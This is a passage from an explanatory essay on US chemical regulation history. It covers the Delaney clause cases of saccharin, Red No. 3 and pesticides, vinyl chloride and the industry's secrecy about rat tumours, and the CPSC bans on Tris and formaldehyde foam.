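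The proposed ban drew protests from consumers, soft-drink companies and doctors who treated children with diabetes. With cyclamate gone, saccharin was the only artificial sweetener on sale in the US. Congress delayed the ban for 18 months, ordered more studies and required a warning on products containing saccharin. It then kept renewing the delay. Some supporters of the clause suspected the FDA of using it to make the clause look ridiculous, since the general safety standard would also have justified a ban. Merrill is more sympathetic to the agency and describes officials who already doubted the clause but had run out of ways to avoid it.

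Scientists later worked out a likely explanation for the tumours. *Saccharin mechanistic data and risk assessment* (1996) describes a theory that large amounts of sodium saccharin combine with protein in the unusual urine of male rats to form tiny crystals. These are toxic to the bladder, and tumours can develop as its cells multiply. Below a certain dose the damage does not occur. According to OEHHA, California's office for assessing health hazards, the International Agency for Research on Cancer concluded in 1999 that the rat mechanism does not apply to people because human urine is too different. Congress dropped the warning label in 2000. CSPI, a consumer group, still advises people to avoid saccharin. It cites a National Cancer Institute study that it says linked artificial sweeteners to bladder cancer, though it accepts that other human studies found no risk.

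The FDA could not have known about the crystals in 1977, and a ban was a reasonable precaution given the evidence it had. But the clause would have required the same ban even if the agency had known about them.

### Why Congress took pesticides out

Two scientific changes made the clause harder to apply. Between 1930 and 1979, chemists became able to detect amounts up to ten million times smaller, and they found unexpected traces of chemicals in food. Carcinogens also turned out to be more common than Hueper had thought. Of about 200 chemicals the National Cancer Institute tested over eight years, 60 per cent caused cancer in animals, although the institute had chosen many of them because they looked suspicious.

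FDA officials responded by looking for exceptions. In 1986 they approved two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for drugs and cosmetics used on the skin, although both had caused cancer in animals. They estimated the highest lifetime risk to a user at one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and one in nine million for Red No. 19, and argued that Congress could not have meant to ban dyes with such tiny risks. In 1987 a federal appeals court agreed that the risks could fairly be called trivial, but ruled that the colour law's clause made no exception for them.

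The problem was worse for pesticides, because the clause applied to some processed foods but not to raw ones. Regulators could weigh a pesticide's benefits when they set a limit for residues on raw crops. The same limit covered processed food unless processing concentrated the residue above it, in which case the residue counted as a food additive and fell under the clause. So a pesticide that caused tumours in rats could be legal on grapes but illegal in raisins. In 1987 a National Academies committee called this the "Delaney paradox" and warned that the clause could keep out new pesticides with very small cancer risks while older, more dangerous ones stayed in use.

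The Environmental Protection Agency, which by then set the limits, tried to exempt negligible risks. An appeals court rejected that policy in 1992, and farmers faced losing pesticides they already used. In 1996 Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act, which removed pesticide residues from the legal definition of a food additive, so the Delaney clause no longer covered them. Residues in raw and processed food now had to meet the same standard, a reasonable certainty of no harm, usually with an extra tenfold margin to protect children. This gave the pesticide industry relief from the clause and health groups a stricter rule for raw food. Congress did not change the Delaney clauses for food additives, colours and animal drugs, although some headlines announced the end of Delaney.

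### Red No. 3

The FDA applied the colour clause again in January 2025, when it revoked approval for Red No. 3, a dye used in sweets, cakes and some medicines. In its order (Federal Register, 2025), the FDA relied on two long feeding studies published in 1987. Male rats developed thyroid tumours when the dye made up 4 per cent of their diet. The dye appears to raise a hormone that stimulates the thyroid, and rodents are much more sensitive to this than people. Mice, gerbils, dogs and female rats did not develop the tumours.

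The FDA called the rat tumours "of limited relevance to humans" and said that the dye met the general standard of a reasonable certainty of no harm. It estimated that the heaviest consumers took in 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. The dose that had no effect on the rats' thyroid hormones was 35.8 milligrams, about 143 times as much (the order gives a margin of 210). The agency nevertheless concluded that the clause required it to revoke the approval "as a matter of law". The clause was decisive, because the FDA gave no other reason for acting.

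The FDA still took 35 years to extend its ban on Red Dye No. 3 to food. In 1990 it cited the same tumours when it ended the dye's use in cosmetics and in medicines applied to the skin. The approval for those uses was only provisional, while the one for food had been permanent since 1969, so the dye remained legal in food. In 1992 the FDA announced that it meant to end the food uses too, but it then took no action, according to Devine News' *FDA revoked authorization for Red Dye No. 3 this year*. It acted only after CSPI and other groups filed a formal petition, so even an "automatic" rule needed someone to make the agency apply it. California had meanwhile passed its own ban in 2023.

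The order takes effect on January 15, 2027, for food and on January 18, 2028, for medicines that people swallow. Shops may keep selling products that manufacturers coloured before those dates. In April 2025 the FDA asked food companies to stop using the dye sooner.

### For and against a fixed trigger

The Delaney clause is a fixed trigger, a rule that sets in advance what must follow from a test result. AI companies try to do the same when they set capability thresholds for their models. The best argument for such a rule is that nobody can identify the victims of a weak carcinogen, so an agency that waited for a visible disaster from a food additive might never act.

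A trigger also protects officials from disputes over doses and rat strains that can keep a popular product on sale for years. Flemming thought Congress should decide openly whether to allow any carcinogen in food. He promised the department would ask for more discretion if scientists learned how to set safe doses.

That promise also shows the clause's main weakness. Scientists did learn more about how some chemicals cause tumours, but Congress never gave the FDA a general power to act on that knowledge. The FDA has to treat a rat tumour that almost certainly means nothing for people the same way as one that indicates a serious danger. Taken literally, the FDA's reasoning on Red No. 3 would also require a ban on saccharin, which still causes tumours in male rats.

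Rigid rules also give officials a reason to avoid the findings that trigger them. Merrill describes the FDA arguing that industrial pollutants in fish were not "additives", and that selenium, a nutrient in animal feed, did not "induce cancer", because it caused tumours only at doses that damaged the liver. Some of these decisions were sensible, but they turned the argument about risk into disputes over definitions that the public could hardly follow.

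The trigger did not remove politics either. It led to a ban on cyclamate, when companies had a substitute, but not on saccharin, when they had none. A trigger may work better if it creates a strong presumption against a chemical, which a company can overturn by proving that the animal result does not apply to people. That would keep the burden of proof on the seller but would also bring back the long scientific disputes that Delaney wanted to prevent. Congress's audit office (GAO 1981) found that food safety experts agreed the clause was too inflexible but disagreed about what should replace it.

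## Vinyl chloride: rat tumours kept private until workers died

Vinyl chloride, the gas that had leaked from PVC bottles into drinks, was far more dangerous to the workers who turned it into plastic. They made the plastic in large closed tanks called reactors, where a crust that still held some of the gas built up on the walls. Falk, Creech and colleagues report in *Hepatic Disease Among Workers at a Vinyl Chloride Polymerization Plant* (1974) that until the late 1960s, managers at B. F. Goodrich's plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had a man lowered into each reactor to chip off the crust.

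The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) eventually protected these workers with a rule issued under a 1970 law that lets it set limits for workplaces. Medical World News (1974) traces that law partly to the coal mine safety act of 1969, which followed the deaths of 78 miners at Farmington, West Virginia. A disaster in another industry had therefore helped to create OSHA's powers before anyone linked vinyl chloride to cancer in people.

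### A limit based on one guinea pig study

In 1954 the Manufacturing Chemists Association (MCA), the industry's trade body, set a workplace limit of 500 parts of vinyl chloride per million parts of air (ppm). A Union Carbide consultant, whom Soffritti and colleagues quote, noted in 1959 that the limit rested on a single 1930s study of guinea pigs. That year V. K. Rowe, a toxicologist at Dow Chemical, warned Goodrich that full-time work at 500 ppm would cause "appreciable injury".

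Dow published its evidence in 1961. Its scientists had exposed rats, guinea pigs, rabbits and dogs to vinyl chloride for seven hours a day, at 50 to 200 ppm for six months and at 500 ppm for four and a half months. Rats had abnormal livers at 500 ppm and slightly heavy livers at 100 ppm, and rabbits had damaged livers at 200 ppm. The experiment was much too short to test for cancer. The scientists recommended that exposure average no more than 50 ppm over an eight-hour day.

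Dow said it adopted that limit in its own plants, though exposures in some jobs there still exceeded it. The rest of the industry kept to 500 ppm. The main advisory limits came from the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a volunteer body with no formal tie to the government. *Vinyl Chloride Toxicology* (Wheeler, 1978), a review by a Union Carbide employee, says that the conference gave more weight to another team's finding of only minor liver changes in rats at far higher doses. The conference kept the 500 ppm figure but made it a ceiling instead of a daily average.

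In 1965 the conference proposed 50 ppm after all, on the advice of a scientist at Esso. Fifty companies told its committee chairman the next year that this was too low, and the committee postponed the change. Since the early 1960s company doctors had been finding acroosteolysis, a painful disease that dissolves the bones of the fingertips, among PVC workers, especially those who cleaned reactors. The MCA hired researchers at the University of Michigan, who advised in 1969 that factories use ventilation to keep vinyl chloride below 50 ppm. An MCA committee voted seven to three to refuse the report as written. It accepted a version that called the cause of the disease unknown and treated 50 ppm only as a sign of good ventilation. Goodrich did start cleaning its reactors with high-pressure hoses, mainly to prevent the disease.

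Sources disagree about the legal limit before 1974. Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* (1975), a legal commentary, gives it as 200 ppm. OSHA's final rule, *Standard for Exposure to Vinyl Chloride* (1974), gives a ceiling of 500 ppm and is more likely to be right, because the limit was OSHA's own. The 200 ppm figure was the hygienists' recommendation from the early 1970s, but OSHA had taken its first limits from their 1968 list and had not updated them.

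### Tumours in Rome and Bologna

The first evidence of cancer came from an attempt to study the bone disease. P. L. Viola, a doctor who worked for the Belgian manufacturer Solvay, exposed rats to 30,000 ppm of vinyl chloride for four hours a day, five days a week, for a year. In May 1970 Viola told a cancer congress in Houston that most of the rats had developed tumours.

That concentration was 60 times the legal limit, and Viola did not think the result applied to people. In 1971 he told American companies that he had also seen tumours at 5,000 ppm, but that 500 ppm still gave workers an adequate margin of safety.

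Cesare Maltoni, who directed a cancer institute in Bologna, thought the question needed a much larger experiment. In July 1971 his team began exposing rats, mice and hamsters to a range of doses, in a programme that eventually used more than 7,000 animals. Public institutions and four European manufacturers paid for it. The team found liver and kidney tumours in rats that had breathed 250 ppm, half the legal limit in American factories.

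In 1972 American manufacturers signed an agreement with the European companies to keep the Italian results confidential. The two groups met at the MCA's offices in Washington on November 14. Before describing the European work, a representative of the British company ICI insisted that everyone clear the tables of paper, so that nobody could take notes.

Soffritti and colleagues say the American companies heard about the tumours at 250 ppm at this November meeting. The Second Circuit, in its 1975 ruling on the eventual limit, *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration*, says the industry knew by January 1973. The judges had a chronology that the MCA itself had published, while Soffritti and colleagues rely on historians who later read the companies' internal papers, so November is the more likely date. On either account, the companies knew about a year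 before the public did.

### What the companies told the government

On January 30, 1973, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which does research for OSHA, published a request for information on 23 workplace hazards, including vinyl chloride. Soffritti and colleagues say companies had to answer, but the NIOSH report *Worker Exposure to Vinyl Chloride in Vinyl Chloride and Polyvinyl Chloride Production* (Jones, 1977) describes only a request. The companies did not brief NIOSH until five and a half months after the request.

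In an internal Union Carbide memo, *Manufacturing Chemists Association Vinyl Chloride Research Projects*, Wheeler (1973) reports on a meeting that May. Participants worried that a letter the MCA had sent to executives in March "could be construed as evidence of an illegal conspiracy by industry" if the information stayed private. A Dow scientist pressed ICI's David Duffield to get the European sponsors' permission to share the results.

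The group also removed several items from the planned presentation, including a small study of Dow workers that had found 8 cancers, against 4.2 in the comparison group, and the recommendation of 50 ppm. According to the memo, the group dropped the recommendation because the government tended to cut such limits by a factor of ten, and no PVC plant could run at 5 ppm.

At the July 17 briefing, the companies probably did tell NIOSH about the tumours at 250 ppm. *Vinyl Chloride Research Program* (Best, 1973), the MCA's confidential notes, records that when a NIOSH scientist asked, Duffield gave 250 ppm as the lowest dose that had produced tumours. Jones supports the notes by confirming that the MCA told NIOSH about tumours in the European study. Soffritti and colleagues, however, write that the companies did not mention the tumours at 250 ppm.

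But Duffield played the finding down, saying there was no reason so far to suspect a threat to human health. The notes do not record him naming the liver. NIOSH's director called the meeting "highly useful". His staff expected to get to vinyl chloride around the middle of the fiscal year, and nobody proposed anything urgent.

### A cancer too rare to be a coincidence

John Creech, the physician at Goodrich's Louisville plant, learned in December 1973 that a third worker there had died of angiosarcoma of the liver. Only 20 to 30 Americans a year developed this cancer. Goodrich told NIOSH on January 22, 1974, and a search of the records soon revealed more cases.

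A rough calculation shows why so few deaths were convincing. The 1978 review by Wheeler puts the national rate at 0.14 cases per million people a year. About 270 people worked in the plant's PVC section, so over ten years the expected number of cases was

270 × 10 × 0.14 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.0004.

Falk and colleagues found five cases diagnosed between 1964 and 1973. Including former employees would raise the expected number of cases, but it would still be far below one.

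A commoner cancer would have been much harder to notice. Wagoner (1974), in *NIOSH Testimony by J. K. Wagoner*, followed 930 men who had worked with vinyl chloride for at least five years at two plants, and compared their deaths with national rates:

| Cause of death, 1950–1973 | Observed | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| All causes | 109 | 105.4 |
| All cancers | 31 | 19.7 |
| Respiratory cancers | 10 | 6.5 |
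| Brain cancers | 4 | 0.7 |
| Liver cancers | 6 | 0.5 |

Total deaths among the men were almost normal. Respiratory cancer and brain cancer each caused between three and four more deaths than expected. If vinyl chloride had no effect, four or more deaths from brain cancer would occur less than 1 per cent of the time, but 10 or more from respiratory cancer would occur about 12 per cent of the time. A plant doctor who saw the respiratory cancers would have had little reason to suspect the gas, and would probably have blamed cigarettes.

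Even with such a rare cancer, the discovery took some luck. Doctors had diagnosed two of the Louisville men with cirrhosis and found the cancer only at autopsy. Another victim had left the industry in 1954 and died in 1969 after years in the military. Wheeler's review argues that nobody could have known before 1974 that the industry had more cases than expected. That is hard to accept for Louisville, where doctors had diagnosed three cases by May 1970 but nobody had connected them.

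### From 500 ppm to 1 ppm

OSHA responded quickly to Goodrich's report with a hearing on February 15, 1974, where Maltoni testified that rats had developed angiosarcoma of the liver at 250 ppm. The workers had the same unusual cancer, which made it much easier to blame the gas. Maltoni's findings had barely circulated before the hearing, even within the government. CDC's *Angiosarcoma of the Liver Among Polyvinyl Chloride Workers* (1997) reprints a federal report of February 9, to which NIOSH contributed. That report mentions only Viola's experiments and describes their doses as far above anything likely in a factory.

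Seventy-three days after Goodrich's report, on April 5, OSHA issued an emergency rule that cut the ceiling from 500 to 50 ppm for six months. OSHA based the rule on the workers' deaths, the tumours in Maltoni's rats, and the fact that some employees were breathing about as much of the gas as those rats had.

Ten days later, officials learned that 50 ppm might not be safe either. The MCA had paid Industrial Bio-Test, a contract laboratory that later became notorious for fabricating tests, to expose mice to the gas. After about seven months at 50 ppm, two of 200 mice had angiosarcoma of the liver. In May, Maltoni reported that rats had also developed tumours at 50 ppm, so the finding did not depend on Industrial Bio-Test alone.

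OSHA now proposed to allow no detectable vinyl chloride. Companies objected that nobody had seen cancer below 50 ppm. Dow added that it had found none among 335 workers exposed to less than 200 ppm. OSHA replied that the study was too small and had left out many of the workers with the longest exposure. It also said that it did not need to wait for human cancers at a given level, and that assuming people were less sensitive than animals would be imprudent.

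The final rule, published on October 4, set a limit of 1 ppm averaged over eight hours and allowed up to 5 ppm for 15 minutes. The eight-hour limit was 2 per cent of a dose that had caused tumours. A scientist from the National Cancer Institute had pointed out at the hearings that regulators would normally be more cautious even with a chemical that did not cause cancer. They would find a dose that had no effect on animals and divide it by 100. Nobody had found such a dose for vinyl chloride.

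The workers' deaths started the regulatory process and the animal results ruled out a limit of 50 ppm, but neither determined the 1 ppm limit. That was roughly the lowest level the proposed monitoring method could reliably detect, and OSHA believed factories could eventually reach it for most jobs.

### The industry goes to court

The Society of the Plastics Industry and several manufacturers challenged the rule. They argued that no medical witness could say whether low exposures were harmful, and that the limit was impossible to meet. An independent consultant had concluded that PVC plants could not realistically get below an average of 10 to 15 ppm.

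In late January 1975 the Second Circuit rejected every claim. Tom Clark, a retired Supreme Court justice, wrote that on such questions "the factual finger points, it does not conclude", but that OSHA had a duty to protect workers even when the research was incomplete. The court accepted the extrapolation from mice to people. Clark thought the companies needed "more faith in their own technological potentialities" when it came to cost and difficulty. Goodrich had already cut average levels at several plants from 35–40 ppm to 12–13 ppm within months, and workers could wear respirators where engineering controls were not enough.

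The commentary in the Environmental Law Reporter supported the limit but criticised this treatment of feasibility as too casual. It also noted that environmentalists had accused another appeals court of waiting for a "body count" before recognising a hazard. In the vinyl chloride case, 13 workers had already died, and Clark mentioned them before the mice. The ruling therefore does not show that judges would have upheld a limit of 1 ppm on animal evidence alone. In a 1980 case about benzene, the Supreme Court made such limits harder to defend by requiring OSHA to show a significant risk.

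Clark was right to be optimistic about the technology. Within the year a manufacturer developed a closed system that kept almost all the gas away from workers, and it licensed the system to competitors at a profit. New cases of the cancer among PVC workers virtually disappeared. Soffritti and colleagues contrast the actual cost of compliance, $278 million, with an industry forecast of up to $90 billion. The comparison may be unfair, because Time reported the $90 billion in 1974 as the annual sales of all the industries that depended on PVC. But the CDC reprint cites another industry-sponsored estimate of more than $25 billion, which was also far too high.

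### Whether publication would have been enough

If the companies had published the rat results in early 1973, OSHA would probably have lowered the limit, though more slowly. The companies expected regulators to act on a recommendation for a lower limit, so they removed it from their presentation. Other agencies were already acting on animal tests. In the same week as OSHA's final rule, the Environmental Protection Agency banned most uses of two pesticides that had caused cancer in mice, even though there were no known human victims.

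Publishing the rat results earlier might not have made regulators act sooner. Maltoni presented early results at a conference in Bologna in April 1973, and regulators do not seem to have noticed. NIOSH heard the figure of 250 ppm that July and did nothing urgent for six months. But NIOSH heard it in a private meeting, from someone who played it down. A published paper reporting liver cancer at half the legal limit would probably have been harder to ignore. Unions and consumer groups, which campaigned in 1974 once the deaths were public, could have used such a paper to campaign earlier.

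Publishing the rat results in 1973 would not have justified a limit of 1 ppm, however. At that point Maltoni had found no tumours at 50 ppm, so his results supported roughly the limit that OSHA chose in its emergency rule. The evidence for a lower limit came later, from a study of mice. The MCA had commissioned that study before anyone reported the deaths, so OSHA might eventually have reached a similar limit anyway, but it would have had to overcome the industry's objections without any victims to point to.

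Wheeler's review claims that faster action by the industry would have revealed the danger "no more than one year" sooner. That is plausible for the rat results, and a year's earlier warning would not have saved the men who had already died. The American victims on Wagoner's list had started working with the gas 12 to 30 years before they fell ill or died. The refusals of the 1960s probably did more harm than the secrecy agreement. A limit of 50 ppm in 1961 would have reduced several of these men's exposure while they still worked in the plants. Dow had published the evidence for that limit, but the animals had liver damage instead of cancer, and no federal agency was yet responsible for setting a limit.

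## Tris and formaldehyde: one agency, two bans based on animal tests

When OSHA limited vinyl chloride in 1974, it had evidence of workers' deaths as well as tumours in animals. Three years later the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), an independent US agency, banned the flame retardant Tris in children's sleepwear because of animal tests, without knowing of anyone who had got cancer from it. In 1982 the CPSC relied on another animal study to ban a type of home insulation that released formaldehyde, but a federal court struck down that ban the next year.

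### A flame retardant in children's pyjamas

Companies had put the chemical in pyjamas because of earlier accidents. In 1971 American television news showed a boy whose pyjamas had caught fire, in footage included in Retro Report's documentary *Safety on Fire*. That year the Commerce Department set a flammability standard for children's sleepwear, which the CPSC later took over. Under the standard, fabric held in a gas flame for three seconds could char by no more than seven inches, even after 50 washes.

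Many manufacturers met the standard by coating polyester and similar fabrics with tris(2,3-dibromopropyl) phosphate, usually called Tris. By early 1977 about half of children's sleepwear contained it. The standard, adopted after visible injuries, had exposed tens of millions of children to a chemical whose maker had run only short-term safety tests.

In January 1977 the chemist Arlene Blum and Bruce Ames, the inventor of the Ames test, published *Flame-Retardant Additives as Possible Cancer Hazards* in *Science*. They reported that Tris caused mutations in bacteria and was more potent in the Ames test than several chemicals known to cause cancer in people. Commercial Tris also contained traces of DBCP, a related chemical that had given rats and mice stomach cancer.

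They also had some evidence that Tris could enter the body. A pair of pyjamas might carry six grams of it on the fabric's surface. Rabbits with Tris on their skin had more bromine in their blood, and a rat that wore a treated gauze pad excreted one of the chemical's breakdown products. Some people had allergic reactions to Tris, which suggested that it passed through human skin too. Young children might also swallow some by sucking their clothes.

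Blum and Ames accepted that burns were a serious problem. They estimated, very roughly, that the sleepwear standards might prevent 3,000 burn injuries and 100 deaths a year among 50 million children. But an extra cancer risk of 1 in 1,000, which no ordinary animal test could detect, would cause 50,000 cancers among the same children. They concluded that companies should stop using Tris even if an animal cancer test then under way at the National Cancer Institute was negative.

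Nobody knew how large the cancer risk was, which weakened this argument. Frank Daniher, an executive at the company that made Tris, asked how a test on bacteria could predict cancer in people. The company commissioned its own tests, and some of these also showed mutations. Daniher later recalled that the company had looked for reliable evidence that Tris saved lives and found only anecdotes.

### The ban of April 1977

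In February 1977 the National Cancer Institute published preliminary results showing that Tris caused cancer in rats and mice. The CPSC had asked the institute to hurry and had run its own tests of how much Tris children might absorb or swallow. On April 7 CPSC (1977) announced a ban on children's clothing that contained Tris, and said it knew of no case in which the chemical had caused cancer in a person.

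About 18 million treated garments were on sale, and families may have owned another 120 million. The commission exempted clothes that people had already washed, because three washes removed much of the chemical. That exemption may have been too generous, since *Children absorb tris-BP flame retardant from sleepwear* (Blum, Gold and colleagues, 1978) reported a breakdown product of Tris in the urine of ten children, eight of whom were wearing well-washed sleepwear.

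Laboratory evidence clearly drove this decision, but manufacturers had already responded to it. In March 1976 the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, petitioned the CPSC about Tris. The industry stopped treating sleepwear with Tris during 1976 because of early scientific findings, according to the commission's account in *TRIS (Chemical Flame Retardant)*, a Reagan Library file of letters from 1981. The ban therefore mainly affected existing stock. Few companies needed Tris to stay in business, because they could switch to fabrics such as modacrylic, which resist fire without added chemicals.

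### Unsold stock and a similar replacement

The commission had banned Tris under the Federal Hazardous Substances Act, which required shops to refund customers and manufacturers to refund shops, leaving manufacturers with the loss. Springs Mills, a textile company, sued, and in June 1977 a federal judge in South Carolina overturned the ban on procedural grounds (*Springs Mills, Inc. v. Consumer Product Safety Com'n*, 1977). The commission kept taking action against Tris goods, and companies never used the chemical in pyjamas again.

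Some firms sold their stock abroad until the CPSC prohibited exports in 1978. That June the commission ordered companies to declare what they still held, and 76 firms reported about nine million garments. By 1981 they had destroyed about 3.9 million, many by cutting them into industrial rags. Almost five million were still in storage, and a few had turned up in shops. The commission thought firms were keeping the clothes partly because Congress might pay for them.

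Senator Strom Thurmond of South Carolina argued that the government should pay because one agency had imposed two conflicting rules. His argument was only partly fair, since the flammability standard had never required Tris. The Carter administration opposed compensation, but a bill that let companies claim their losses in a federal court became law at the end of 1982.

Many pyjama makers had meanwhile turned to chlorinated Tris, a similar chemical. Blum and Ames tested it and found that it also caused mutations. The CPSC did not try to ban it, and companies withdrew it from pyjamas voluntarily. It remained in use in furniture foam, partly because of a flammability standard that California had adopted in 1975. A 2011 study found it in 36 of 101 baby products.

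### The law that was supposed to get chemicals tested

Blum and Ames pointed out that no government agency could make companies test flame retardants for cancer. They hoped that the new Toxic Substances Control Act, which President Ford had signed in October 1976, might eventually solve the problem.

The proposal was five years old by then. In 1971 the president's environmental advisers had argued that the laws on drugs, food and pesticides left most industrial chemicals unchecked. Both houses of Congress passed bills in 1972 and again in 1973, but could not agree on how closely the government should screen new chemicals before sale. In 1973 a Michigan supplier mistakenly shipped a flame retardant instead of a cattle-feed additive, and the state's farmers had to destroy about 30,000 cattle and 1.5 million chickens. The vinyl chloride deaths followed in 1974, and in 1975 doctors discovered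 that the pesticide Kepone had poisoned workers in Hopewell, Virginia. These incidents probably helped end the deadlock, much as the elixir deaths had sped up a drug bill that was already in Congress.

The new act gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power over industrial chemicals but left most of the burden of proof with the government. About 62,000 chemicals stayed on sale without new tests. A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the EPA 90 days in advance, but it did not have to test the chemical first.

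The EPA could order tests only by issuing a formal rule. It first had to show that a chemical "may present an unreasonable risk", that existing data were too limited to judge the risk, and that testing was necessary. This was close to circular, because the agency needed evidence of danger before it could order the tests to find it. It could skip the first requirement if companies made a chemical in large amounts and many people were exposed to it, but it still had to write a rule, which could take years. By 2005 the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the original 62,000 chemicals, according to Congress's audit office.

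Restricting a chemical was also hard, even when it was known to have harmed many people. In 1989 the EPA banned most asbestos products, long after doctors had linked asbestos to thousands of deaths. A federal appeals court overturned the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), largely because the EPA had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome way to control the risk.

Congress eased both problems in 2016. The EPA can now order tests when it needs data to evaluate a chemical, without first showing that the chemical may be dangerous. It decides whether a risk is unreasonable without considering costs. It must also rule on each new chemical before a company may start making it. But companies still have no general duty to test new chemicals, and the EPA has to justify each test order.

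### Benzene and the demand for a number

In 1978 OSHA cut the workplace limit for benzene from 10 to 1 ppm. OSHA knew that heavy exposure caused leukaemia, but it had little evidence about exposures below 10 ppm. It assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe and chose the lowest level it thought companies could achieve.

The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in July 1980. In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that OSHA first had to find that workers faced a "significant risk" under the existing limit, and that a lower one would reduce it. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would plainly not be significant, he wrote, but a reasonable person might well object to a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from petrol fumes. OSHA did not need scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions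 if reputable scientists supported them.

Four justices dissented, including Thurgood Marshall, who accused the majority of ignoring the plain meaning of the law. The ruling still allowed OSHA to base limits on animal tests, but the agency could no longer justify a limit just by showing that a chemical caused cancer at some dose. It had to estimate roughly how many people would be harmed at the doses they were exposed to. OSHA did this for benzene, using new studies of workers, and finally imposed the 1 ppm limit in 1987.

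### Foam insulation and the nasal tumours in rats

Installers pump urea-formaldehyde foam into the walls of houses, where it hardens and gives off formaldehyde gas, mostly in the first few months. In 1976 a consumer office in Denver asked the CPSC for a safety standard, and residents complained of sore eyes, coughs and headaches. Some families moved out. Unlike Tris, the foam was already linked to visible harm, though not to cancer.

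The cancer evidence came from the chemical industry. In October 1979 the Chemical Industry Institute of Toxicology, a laboratory that chemical companies paid for, reported nasal cancer in rats that had breathed formaldehyde. It had exposed groups of 240 rats, half of each sex, for six hours a day, five days a week, for up to two years. Ashford, Ryan and Caldart (1983), in *A Hard Look at Federal Regulation of Formaldehyde*, give the final results:

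| Formaldehyde in the air (ppm) | Rats examined | Malignant nasal tumours | Benign nasal tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 232 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.0 | 236 | 0 | 8 |
| 5.6 | 235 | 2 | 6 |
| 14.3 | 232 | 106 | 7 |

Nobody could put the result at the highest dose down to chance. The harder question was what it implied for lower doses. If the cancer rate had fallen in proportion to the dose, the rats at 5.6 ppm should have had about

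(106 / 232) × (5.6 / 14.3) × 235 ≈ 42 malignant tumours.

Formaldehyde may cause cancer mainly at doses high enough to damage the lining of the nose, which would make low doses much safer than a straight-line extrapolation from high doses predicts. Only two mice at the highest dose developed nasal tumours, too few to be statistically significant.

The CPSC organised a panel of 16 government scientists, who concluded in November 1980 that formaldehyde "should be presumed to pose a carcinogenic risk to humans". The commission then used a computer model to extrapolate from the rat results to the lower levels found in homes. In 1,164 homes with the foam, the average formaldehyde level over nine years was 0.08 ppm, compared with 0.03 ppm in 103 homes without it. For someone who spent 16 hours a day in a home with the foam for nine years, the estimated extra risk of cancer was between zero and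 51 in a million. In February 1982 the commission voted four to one to ban the foam, citing both cancer and irritation.

### Why the court struck down the ban

Foam makers challenged the ban in a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit. Under the product safety law, judges could uphold a ban only if "substantial evidence" in the record supported it, a stricter test than many agencies faced. In *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), the court ruled that the evidence did not meet this test.

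Their first objection was to the measurements. The commission wanted to know the risk in an average home, but residents of 827 of the 1,164 homes had complained about their health. Homes with badly installed foam, and therefore more gas, were probably over-represented. A Canadian study suggested that such a sample would raise the average. It found a mean of 0.054 ppm in foam-insulated homes whose owners had made inquiries, 0.040 ppm in randomly chosen foam-insulated homes, and 0.034 ppm in homes without the foam. The commission replied that the Canadian researchers had ignored how long ago the foam was installed.

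The judges also objected to estimating the risk from a single experiment. "To make precise estimates, precise data are required," the court wrote. The judges said 240 rats was a small number, and that the estimate would have changed drastically if 20 more or 20 fewer had developed cancer. The dose had also varied, with one reading of 32.4 ppm.

The industry had also cited 11 studies of some 10,000 workers, none of which had found a significant increase in cancer. The judges did not think this proved formaldehyde safe, since the studies were unlikely to detect a risk of about 1 in 20,000. The court agreed that the complaints of irritation pointed to a real problem, but said they did not show how likely a typical resident was to fall ill. It added that the commission should have used the Federal Hazardous Substances Act, the law it had used for Tris, which gave companies a formal hearing and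 the right to cross-examine witnesses.

### Replies to the ruling

Ashford and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that the judges had overlooked part of the record. The commission had compared homes with and without complaints, grouped by the age of the foam, and found no statistically significant difference. Using only the homes without complaints would have lowered the estimate from 51 in a million to between 34 and 40 in a million.

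The ruling's critics also disputed that the rat study was small, since it used 120 animals of each sex at each dose instead of the usual 50. A second study, at New York University, had produced similar results. By 18 months, 10 per cent of its rats had died with malignant tumours, compared with 14.5 per cent of those at the highest dose in the industry study. Federal agencies had agreed in 1979 that they could treat a chemical as a cancer risk after one well-run animal test, because a second would take two to four years. The critics argued that whether to wait was a policy question, and that the judges had substituted their own answer for the commission's.

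The court's objection to the sample of homes was stronger than its objection to the rat experiment. The agency could have sampled homes at random, which would have settled an obvious doubt. But the rat experiment was precise enough for its purpose. If the true rate was the 103 in 240 that the court cited, chance would move the count by 20 or more only about 1 per cent of the time. By simple proportion, a change of 20 would alter the estimated risk by about a fifth. The main source of uncertainty was the extrapolation from 14.3 ppm to 0.08 ppm, which could change the estimate a hundredfold. Testing more rats at the top dose would have done little to reduce that uncertainty.

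The CPSC asked the court to reconsider, without success. The solicitor general, the government's top courtroom lawyer, then decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court, though he told the commission that he did not disagree with the merits of the ban, according to CPSC's *Ban On UFFI Lifted*. Massachusetts had its own ban, which the state's highest court upheld five days after the federal ruling, under a less demanding standard of review.

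Judges had now overturned both of the commission's bans. The Tris ruling made little practical difference because companies had already given up the chemical, but the foam ruling mattered to manufacturers, who still wanted to sell their product. In October 1983 the commission still called the foam hazardous but could do little more than monitor sales and complaints (CPSC 1983).

Other agencies read the same rat study but did not regulate formaldehyde at first. In March 1981 EPA officials decided that the evidence required them to consider it for priority action under the Toxic Substances Control Act, but the Reagan administration's appointees declined to proceed. In January 1982 OSHA refused a union petition for an emergency limit. OSHA estimated 4.4 deaths per 1,000 workers at 3 ppm, the legal limit at the time. That was more than 80 times the highest risk the CPSC had estimated for the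 foam, although the two figures came from different calculations and covered different lengths of exposure. OSHA's estimate was also well above the one-in-a-thousand risk that Stevens had suggested a reasonable person might find significant. OSHA did not lower the limit to 1 ppm until 1987.

### Formaldehyde since 2024

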